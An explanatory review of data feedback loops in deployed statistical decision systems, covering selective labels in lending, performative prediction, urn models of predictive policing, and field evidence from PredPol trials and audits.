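# Self-Reinforcing Data Feedback in Deployed Decision Systems: The Evidence and the Remedies

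## What is a data feedback loop, and what would prove that one exists?

A data feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's decisions affect the data that later trains it or its successor. Such loops can arise wherever an organisation uses a statistical model to decide which loans to grant, which streets to patrol, which videos to show or which patients to test, and then updates the model with the resulting data.

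Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above 80%. The model estimates 70% for recent immigrants because the old loan files include only a handful of them, several of whom defaulted. In fact, 90% would repay, but the lender rejects them all, so it collects no repayment data on them. A year later, it updates the model using the loans it made. None of those loans went to recent immigrants, so nothing in the data raises the estimate, and the lender rejects them again. Meanwhile, the lender's figures look healthy because most of the borrowers it approved repay.

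The opposite mistake, overrating a group, tends to get corrected because the lender makes the loans, sees some of them fail, and lowers its estimate at the next update. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this asymmetry while consulting for a microlending company whose human loan officers made the decisions. Repayment data showed whether the model was right when it would have refused someone the officers approved, but when it would have approved someone they refused, there was no loan and so no repayment data to check.

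Training means fitting a model to past cases with known answers, called labels, such as repaid or defaulted, clicked or ignored, ill or healthy. Retraining repeats the fitting on newer cases. Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that a decision let through. The term goes back to *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further instances in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

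Selective labels distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Lenders have long tried to correct for this by estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference.

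### Loops through the training data, and other loops

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms that require different evidence. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops in them by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who applies at all | a group with many refusals stops applying |
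| Individual | the person | a loan, or its refusal, alters someone's real ability to repay |
| Feature | the measurements of the person | a repaid loan raises the credit score |
| Outcome | the result that the model predicts | a higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default |
| ML model | which cases join the training data | only approved applicants leave a repayment record |

The cases below in policing, lending, content ranking and medicine mainly concern the ML model loop. According to Pagan and colleagues, this loop does not exist if every case joins the dataset whatever the decision was, however often the developers retrain. A rain forecaster can retrain every night without creating one, because the forecast affects neither the rain nor whether the gauge records it. The other four mechanisms matter here when their effects re-enter training. A bank creates a feedback loop if its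 high interest rate causes a default and it trains its next model on that default. If the bank never retrains, it may have harmed the borrower, but that harm does not affect any later model.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This wording covers altered measurements as well as altered training data and does not distinguish between them.

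A related idea is performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named in *Performative Prediction*. The term describes predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. For example, a platform that expects a viewer to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers to it, and the road fills. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described.

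Performative effects and selective labels often occur together, but either can exist alone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, separate them with a small example in which nobody reacts to the model, so all the harm comes from missing labels. There are two types of applicant, coded −1 and +1, and everyone of both types repays. Nine in ten are of type −1. The model scores an applicant by multiplying the code by a single number θ, which can range from zero to a ceiling B, and the lender approves scores of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best fit would be θ = 0, which approves everyone. But if θ starts above zero, only type +1 gets loans. They all repay, retraining on their loans raises θ to B, and the other 90% of applicants are still refused, although all of them are creditworthy. The example is crude because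 the model has only one parameter, so raising one type's score automatically lowers the other's. A richer model need not extrapolate so badly.

### Amplifying and damping

In an amplifying loop, the new data pushes later decisions further in the same direction, while in a damping loop it pushes them back. Many writers call these loops "positive" and "negative" instead, but Pagan and colleagues point out that some use "negative" for a loop that dampens and others for a loop that does harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will be back in hospital within weeks can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

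Amplifying loops need not run away. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple model in which an outcome, say the time people spend watching a video, depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the platform's own prediction. Retraining then follows the rule

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

where $f_t$ is the current prediction, $f^*$ the quality, α the weight of quality and β the strength of the feedback. Set α to 1. With β = 0.5 the predictions settle at twice what quality alone would warrant; with β = −0.5 they settle at two thirds of it. At β = 1 or above they grow without limit unless the developers add a penalty on large predictions, and below −1 they swing ever more widely, so damping is no guarantee of calm either. The cases that are hardest to notice are probably the ones in the middle, where the numbers converge, everything looks steady, and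 the level is wrong.

### Four links

To say that a deployed system contains a data feedback loop that matters is to make four claims at once:

1. The decision changes what the organisation records.
2. The record enters training.
3. The retrained model decides differently because of it.
4. The change persists or grows against a control.

A data feedback loop makes a model decide differently from how it would have decided if its own earlier decisions had not filtered its training data. This can happen even when the model's behaviour stays the same over time. For example, a lender that rejected recent immigrants last year may reject them again this year only because its model was trained on a record shaped by its own refusals.

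The right control also depends on whether the error grows or only persists. A frozen-model control is a comparison group whose decisions come from a model that is never retrained, so it isolates the effect of retraining. It suits an error that grows from one round to the next. It would miss the lender's error, because the frozen model also keeps rejecting immigrants. To detect an error that persists without growing, the control must be a model retrained on data that include outcomes for some of the people the lender would normally refuse.

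Much of the evidence offered for a loop supports only one of these claims, or none. A skewed dataset may have been skewed before any model existed, and its owners may never train on it. Biased predictions don't prove a loop either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) collects well-known cases. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Researchers showed in 2019 that a health-care algorithm favoured white patients because its designers had used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. These findings are serious, but they describe a model at one moment. The error over costs would be just as large if the designers had trained the model only once.

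A feedback loop can exist even when a model is accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining doesn't change such a model, and the incoming data never provide evidence against it. They compare stable models to echo chambers and note that a model with smaller errors may still exist.

### Grades of evidence

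Simulations rank lowest, along with purely mathematical models such as the urn model that researchers have applied to police patrols. The programmer writes the links into a simulation, so the result can show that a loop is possible and how it would unfold, but not that one occurred. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the outcome. In a simulated video platform that Pagan and colleagues built, clicks came only from users who had received the recommendation, and errors about the less interested group lasted far longer than errors about the keener one. Those errors eventually faded because noise in the measurements occasionally lifted a member of the neglected group over the threshold, which supplied the missing data. The lender in the example by Valdrighi and colleagues has no such noise and never recovers. Determining which of the two a real bank resembles requires evidence from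 that bank.

An observational audit examines the logs of a deployed system. It ranks higher because the system is real, but relying on logs makes it hard to establish cause. Today's predictions and tomorrow's are nearly always strongly correlated, even without feedback, because the same people and pages keep their characteristics. More data of the same sort may not help. As Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a model usually computes its prediction from a person's features by a fixed rule, which can make it impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

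Researchers can estimate the causal effect of a single link in a feedback loop, usually by introducing some deliberate randomness. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) define feedback as the difference between the prediction a system makes tomorrow and the one it would have made if it had never published today's. Nobody can observe the second prediction, so they propose adding a little random noise to each published prediction and then regressing tomorrow's predictions on that noise. The noise is unrelated to anything else that could affect tomorrow's predictions, so if they change with it, today's published predictions caused the change.

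Wager and colleagues hold the model fixed, so their method detects feedback through the measured features but not through retraining. Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine and about 100,000 logged data points, but they themselves added the feedback to the historical logs. The pilot therefore tested the detector without establishing whether the search engine had a loop. More generally, estimating one link at a bank and another at a video platform does not show that either has a loop.

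The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment that follows the model after retraining, preferably over several rounds. An ordinary A/B test, which assigns users at random to an old or a new algorithm, usually doesn't provide this evidence because both algorithms train on the pooled data. If users of the new algorithm click on more recent videos, those clicks also train the old algorithm, and the two groups become more alike. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a remedy called data diversion, in which each algorithm trains only on data from its own users. A stricter version also divides the videos between the groups.

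Isolation leaves each algorithm with less data to train on, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that the loss is worst when only a small share of users gets the new algorithm. There is evidence that the contamination happens in practice. Brennan and colleagues analysed a test on a large recommender system that assigned whole countries either to the existing algorithm or to one favouring recent content. Among countries that kept the existing algorithm, engagement with the favoured content was higher in those whose viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries before the test. That suggests that data from one set of users changed what the system recommended to another. Overlap was not randomly assigned, so this part of the analysis is closer to an audit than to an experiment.

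### Tools for breaking a loop or detecting one

Exploration means deliberately taking some decisions that the model does not favour, to learn what would happen. The lender might approve one in fifty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates selective labels to bandit problems, in which a player choosing among slot machines learns the payout only of the machine just played. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes recommending items at random as the naive version of exploration, since random recommendations are of little use.

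A propensity is the probability that the system would make the decision it made. Under a fixed cut-off, every decision has a propensity of one, so the alternative never happens. If the lender approves one in fifty applicants at random, each of those loans has a propensity of 0.02, and an analyst can count it fifty times to represent the applicants who were rejected. This correction is called inverse propensity weighting.

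Counterfactual logging means recording each decision together with its propensity (the probability of making that decision), so that analysts can later use the log to evaluate or train other decision rules. The system has to log this when it makes the decision, because analysts who have only the outcome years later may be unable to work out how likely the decision was.

A holdout population is a randomly chosen group to which the organisation does not apply the model's decisions, so its outcomes show what happens without the model. It differs from a holdout set, which is data that machine-learning engineers set aside for testing. A lender's holdout set comes from the same approved loans as its training data, so it also leaves out rejected applicants.

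## Why can retraining on one's own results lead to a wrong answer?

The best-known demonstration of a data feedback loop is a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the city's police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest sellers of predictive policing software in the United States. The algorithm is based partly on models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. The squares of the city map with the highest predictions become the next day's patrol targets.

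To check the predictions against something other than police data, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime from a national survey of drug use and a synthetic population (artificial residents who match Oakland's demographics). By this estimate, drug use varied little across the city. Yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the areas outside them. Over 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

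So far this is only a skewed dataset, and the algorithm would have copied the skew without any retraining. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which the police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the training data for later days. Compared with a baseline run without the extra crimes, the algorithm predicted an ever larger gap between targeted and untargeted squares. The baseline is a proper control, so all four links hold inside the simulation. But Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two runs.

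PredPol objected to the choice of data. The company has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Lum added that the loop does not depend on the survey estimate, because extra discoveries in targeted places would make even a perfectly representative dataset unrepresentative. That is true if patrols add crimes to the record. How many they add depends on which crimes the record covers. Officers on patrol will discover plenty of drug possession, but a victim usually reports a burglary whether or not a patrol car is nearby.

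### An urn with two districts

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) simplified the problem enough to prove what happens. In their model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. The chance of discovering a crime there is $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the district's true crime rate. If the officer discovers one, they add another ball of the same colour.

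This is a version of the Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. Let $x$ be the share of red balls, which is also the chance that the officer patrols A today. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so only the days that add a ball matter. On those days,

$$P(\text{new ball is red}) = \frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

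Suppose first that the districts have equal crime rates. The rates cancel, and the chance that the new ball is red is $x$. An urn that is 70% red gains red balls 70% of the time, so on average it stays 70% red, and nothing pulls it towards the correct 50%. Chance moves the share early on, when each ball changes it a lot, and then the share settles.

The share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters equal to the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 90 red balls and 10 black, the long-run share of patrols in A averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even though the two districts are identical. A longer history makes things worse in one respect, because it keeps the long-run share closer to the original skew. If the officer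 ignored the urn and chose a district each morning by tossing a fair coin, the records would eventually show that the districts are alike.

Now let the rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B. From an even start, the next ball is red with probability 0.10/0.21, or 47.6%. That is also the share of patrols A ought to get, since Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime. But the share does not stop there. Once the urn is 47.6% red, the officer visits A less often, so the next ball is red with a probability of only 45.2%. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, supplies the theorem that settles where this ends. It uses the drift, the average push on the share at each step, which here is proportional to

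$$f(x) = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x(1-x)$$

If B has more crime, the drift is negative for every $x$ between 0 and 1. A's share therefore falls towards zero wherever the urn starts, and B ends up with all the patrols.

The theorem gives the limit but not how fast the urn approaches it, and for rates this close the approach is extremely slow. Leaving chance aside, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, an urn that starts with equal numbers would need about 31 billion times as many black balls before A's share of patrols fell to 10%, an increase no police force will ever reach. With rates of 10% and 30%, a 27-fold increase is enough. Training only on a limited window of recent data, as PredPol's algorithm does, speeds up the shift because each new crime then counts for more.

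It is also debatable whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake. An officer who only wanted to discover the most crimes should spend every day there, since 11% is higher than 10%. The urn's failure is clearer if the records are supposed to measure crime, because in the long run they would imply that practically all crime happens in B, when the true split is nearly even.

### Crimes that residents report

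Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not the officer is there. Ensign and colleagues add them to the urn every day, with weight $w_r$ for reported crimes and $w_d$ for discovered ones, where the weights sum to 1. They assume that both sources reflect the true crime rates. A then gains $w_d\lambda_A x + w_r\lambda_A$ balls a day on average, and B gains $w_d\lambda_B(1-x) + w_r\lambda_B$. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Solving for that point gives a quadratic equation, and if A is the district with less crime, the long-run share is

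$$x^* = m - \sqrt{m^2 - \kappa\lambda^*}$$

where $\lambda^* = \lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$ is the correct share, $m$ is short for $(1+\kappa)/2$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}$$

compares the weight of the reports with the strength of the feedback.

If the weights are equal and the true rates are 0.1 and 0.3, A has a quarter of the crime, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.25. The numerator of κ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so κ is 2 and $m$ is 1.5. The formula becomes 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5), which is about 0.177, so A gets about 17.7% of patrols instead of the 25% it should get.

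The result depends heavily on the weights. For a district with a crime rate of 10%, the formula gives these long-run shares of patrols:

| Weight on residents' reports | If the other district's rate is 30% | If the other district's rate is 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 24.0% | 47.5% |
| 1 (correct share) | 25.0% | 47.6% |

The extreme result for 10% and 11% holds only if the records contain no reports at all. Giving reports a tenth of the weight raises A's share from zero to 37.6%, and giving them half leaves an error of about one percentage point. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports weaken the feedback without removing it, but when districts are similar, the remaining effect may be too small to matter. The error is larger when crime rates differ a lot, and they point out that this is when a forecast would be most useful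 to the police.

### Discarding incidents to correct the count

The urn model gives a wrong answer because the number of crimes discovered in a district depends on both its crime rate and how often the officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of how often the officer visits by having the officer draw a second ball after discovering a crime, and record the crime only if the two balls have different colours.

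If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, this rule discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In general, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and the chance of adding a black one becomes $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so their ratio is always $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$, however uneven the patrols are. The urn then converges to the correct share. Residents' reports don't need this filter, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

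Discarding incidents this way is equivalent to inverse propensity weighting, which counts each crime in A $1/x$ times and each crime in B $1/(1-x)$ times. Multiplying both weights by $x(1-x)$ preserves their ratio and gives $1-x$ and $x$, the probabilities that the filter keeps a crime in A and B respectively. Ensign and colleagues trace the weighted version to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since 1952 to correct for unequal chances of selection.

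Weighting keeps all the data, whereas filtering discards 82% of discovered crimes when crime rates are equal and patrols are split 90 to 10. But filtering works on the inputs, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Both methods require knowing the probability of each patrol, and getting that right in a live system is a separate problem.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the Oakland data from Lum and Isaac. They paired the district with the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379) and then with a randomly chosen district (7). For the three districts' true rates, they used survey-based estimates of 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. Patrols should be proportional to these rates, so the first district should get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random district.

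They first ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days, with each ball having a 1% chance of removal each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When the urn used only discovered crimes, the busiest district ended up with all the patrols in both pairings. With the filter, its share settled near the correct values. Giving reported crimes equal weight reduced the unfiltered error but did not eliminate it, and the filter again removed it.

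They then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of data, and simulated a year 300 times. Without the filter, the results were messier than the urn suggests, as the busiest district's share varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. With the filter, it stayed around 56.7% and 61.0%, though with a lot of noise. This confirms that the filter works on a more realistic algorithm, but not that Oakland's police would have discovered crimes in those proportions, because the simulation generated its crimes from the assumed rates.

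### What the proof assumes

The proof requires discovered and reported crimes to track true crime. If officers notice more crime in one district than in another, or residents there call the police more readily, the filtered urn converges to the wrong share. Akpinar and colleagues show how large the error from uneven reporting can be. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a victim survey and trained a PredPol-style model on the reported crimes alone. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. In Usaquén, where victims reported least, the model predicted about a fifth as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it predicted 26% too many.

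Patrols did not influence the data in that simulation, so the error came entirely from reporting and involved no feedback loop. The filter would not help, since it acts only on crimes that officers discover. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) also describes the filter as tailored to systems trained on arrest data. Giving residents' reports more weight therefore weakens the feedback, but it also ties patrols more closely to any bias in those reports.

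The proof also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, so the crime rates in the urn stay fixed however often the officer visits. If patrols did prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district would have fewer crimes to record, which would send later patrols elsewhere and could turn an amplifying loop into a damping one. Vendors of these systems make this argument, and only field evidence can settle how strong the effect is.

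*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic simulation, replaying 300 days of real crime records from Baltimore with 40 or 400 officers spread over the city's neighbourhoods. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. Under PredPol's algorithm, patrols grew more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

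The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods also narrowed for a time in some runs, as shifts in real crime drew patrols elsewhere. Amplification was therefore not constant, unlike in the urn. This makes sense if the loop magnifies whatever pattern is in the recent data. Semsar and colleagues still assumed, without testing, that the city's records were complete and that patrols deter no crime.

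Finally, every district must keep some chance of a visit. The urn always contains at least one ball of each colour, provided that old balls never disappear, so every district can still be drawn. PredPol usually sends patrols only to the squares with the highest predictions, so a square just below the cut-off has no chance of a patrol. Officers on these patrols discover nothing there, and no filter or weight can recover crimes that nobody recorded.

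### Stopping too early

Greedy choice, which means always choosing the option that looks best so far, can settle on the wrong district, whereas the urn only exaggerates a real difference between districts. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to A and a 30% chance on each visit to B. The officer visits each district once and from then on always goes to the one with more discovered crimes per visit. There is a 7% probability (0.1 × 0.7) that the officer discovers a crime on the first visit to A but not on the first visit to B. B's average is then zero. A's average falls with each visit without a discovery but never reaches zero, so the officer never returns to B.

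*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a trap of this kind as the classic example of greedy failure, and cites proofs that it persists with substantial probability even when the learner starts with many samples of each option. The paper's own model covers people who make several choices in a row and share their results, such as users trying out prompts on an AI system. Each person has a reason to experiment a little, because what they learn on the first try helps with the next. Even so, in every version of the problem the paper considers, the group has some probability of abandoning the better option for good.

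Even a far-sighted learner can stop experimenting too early. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shopkeeper who does not know how well goods will sell at each of a few possible prices. The shopkeeper will try an unpromising price if the information seems worth the lost profit. But future profits count for less than present ones, so after enough bad luck with one price, another trial costs more than it is expected to bring in. The shopkeeper then sensibly gives up on that price, even though it may be the best one.

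More data from the chosen option may not reveal the mistake. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses this through the idea of a decoy, an option for which a false theory of the rewards and the true one predict the same reward. A learner who holds the false theory keeps choosing the decoy, and the results keep matching the prediction. The lender who refuses all recent immigrants is in much the same position.

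*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) is one of several studies to find that greedy choice can come close to the best possible performance when the cases are varied enough. For example, a lender with very diverse applicants will approve some who share traits with the people it usually refuses, and so will learn about those traits without trying to. This depends on the traits having the same effect among the people it approves and the people it refuses. Variety probably helps less with patrols, where the same streets come up every day.

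Ensign and colleagues later designed a patrol rule that does not get stuck. In *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), they treat each deployment of officers as a choice in a bandit problem and measure how many more crimes are missed than under the best fixed deployment. Under their rule, this excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of days, so its daily average shrinks towards zero. They apply the same reasoning to parole, another case of selective labels. The resulting algorithm releases some prisoners at random, which they concede "might not be a tenable practical solution".

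## Did predictive policing create such loops in practice?

Los Angeles police tested PredPol's algorithm in a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each made a map of a division, marking twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes as predicted locations for burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Patrol officers received one of the two maps at random. They were told to spend any spare time in the boxes and did not know that there were two kinds of map.

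The trial's original purpose was to test whether the algorithm predicted and prevented more crime than the analysts did. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), which also covers a trial in Kent, England, reports that the algorithm's forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' did. At average patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm prevented more crime.

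Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, went back to the trial to compare arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the answer. They found about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per recorded crime were about equal or lower:

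| Division | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. Arrests across whole divisions did not rise on days when police used the algorithm's maps. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between the two kinds of map, either inside the boxes or across the divisions.

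Officers often make an arrest when they discover an offence on patrol, so a patrol that discovers many extra offences should raise the ratio of arrests to crimes. For example, if a box has 100 crimes and 10 arrests, and officers then discover 10 more offences and make an arrest for each, the ratio rises from 10% to 18%. The ratio did not rise like this in Los Angeles, so the extra arrests there seem to have come mainly from the algorithm choosing places with more crime.

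However, the trial did not test the effects of retraining. Officers patrolled the boxes on both kinds of day, so the comparison cannot show how much a patrol adds to the crime record of a place that would otherwise go unpatrolled. The maps alternated within the same division, and each new forecast drew on recent crimes whichever map officers had followed, so the data were pooled, as in an ordinary A/B test. The algorithm also trained on reported property crimes, not arrests, so most of the extra arrests probably never reached it. Semsar and colleagues likewise object that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use.

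Brantingham and colleagues are fairly careful about how far their result extends. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department trains the algorithm on arrests or on offences that officers pursue at their discretion.

### What a patrol adds to the record

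*Algorithmic Policing*, a draft study by Jabri (2023), comes closer to measuring how patrols affect crime records. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol selected 24 boxes per district each shift. Until 20 November 2019, the software based its daytime boxes on car burglary, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and calls reporting gunshots. The police then added residential and commercial burglary, which changed some of the boxes.

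PredPol's software kept computing the old set of boxes in the background but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare old-style boxes that officers received before the change with old-style boxes that nobody received after it. The comparison adjusts for each box's crime history and for whether the box also appeared on the new list. These are the estimated effects of sending a box to officers:

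| Recorded events | Change per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average per 1,000 boxes | Did PredPol train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 | Yes, though on some burglaries only after the change |
| Calls reporting gunshots | +0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 | No |

The fall in serious crime is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 6 per 1,000. As a check, Jabri used a neural network to estimate PredPol's unpublished scores, compared boxes just above and just below the company's cut-off, and found a fall of about 5 per 1,000. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding boxes. The rise in traffic incidents narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only suggestive.

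Racial disparities grew in some types of arrest. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents rose disproportionately among Black people. Jabri found no clear disparity in arrests for serious property crime.

The gunshot calls matter most for feedback because PredPol trained on them and they rose when officers received the box. Residents may be more likely to call when a patrol car is nearby, or officers may hear the shots and report them. Jabri treats the increase mainly as evidence that officers visited the boxes, because the jurisdiction kept no data on where its cars went.

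On these estimates, each extra gunshot call came with about five fewer serious crimes. If the algorithm gave every event the same weight, patrols would on balance have lowered a box's score and sent later patrols elsewhere. This calculation is rough, partly because the serious crimes include burglaries that the old boxes did not count. But it suggests that any loop in this jurisdiction was damping overall, though part of it was amplifying.

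Which effect wins depends on the type of crime. Let $v$ be the share of offences that the police would record without a patrol, $d$ the share that a patrol deters, and $q$ the share of otherwise unrecorded offences that the patrol discovers. For every offence that would have happened without a patrol, the police record $v$ offences if they stay away and

$$(1-d)\,[\,v + (1-v)\,q\,]$$

if they patrol. The patrol therefore raises the count only if

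$$q > \frac{d\,v}{(1-d)(1-v)}$$

American victims report about 63% of robberies, according to survey figures cited by Akpinar and colleagues. If a patrol deters 10% of robberies, officers must discover 19% of the unreported ones before the recorded number goes up. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so suppose the police would learn of only 1% of it without a patrol. With the same deterrence, officers need to discover just over 0.1% of the rest for the recorded number to go up.

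Robbery is therefore likely to produce a damping loop, while drug possession is likely to produce an amplifying one. Damping can also distort the algorithm's predictions, because in the data a street that is quiet only while officers are there looks like one that doesn't need them.

Researchers still disagree about how much patrols deter crime. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other randomised trials of predicted hot spots. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. The other, in Pittsburgh, found that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) say in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have shown no crime-prevention benefit.

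If patrols deter almost no crime, even a few offences discovered by officers will make the loop self-reinforcing, although the effect may be very weak. Officers in Pittsburgh made four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols. They may have recorded offences without arresting anyone, but such a low arrest rate suggests that patrols rarely led to the kind of discovery that drives the simulations.

### Whether officers followed the predictions

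A prediction cannot change the record if officers ignore it. The largest body of evidence on this is a 2021 audit of PredPol by The Markup, an American news organisation. Gizmodo, a technology news site, had found the company's patrol reports on an unsecured server. The audit covers 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021.

The predictions were spread very unevenly across neighbourhoods. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. About a tenth of neighbourhoods received no predictions at all. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software made 12,187 predictions in less than two years for a single neighbourhood of 1,810 people, though the company blamed part of this on the police setting up too many shifts. These disparities do not establish that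 the predictions created a feedback loop.

The Markup then filed more than 100 requests for police records. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. This is consistent with the doubling of arrests in Los Angeles, because the trial compared places that the algorithm chose with places that analysts chose, and the algorithm's places had more crime. The Markup compared the same places on different days, which comes closer to measuring the effect of the prediction itself.

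The Markup's result could mean that patrols led to few arrests or that officers did not go to the predicted locations. Almost no department released data that could show which explanation was right. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions, but those records may be incomplete. Portage, Michigan, supplied data for two days from a period of almost three years. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at a few.

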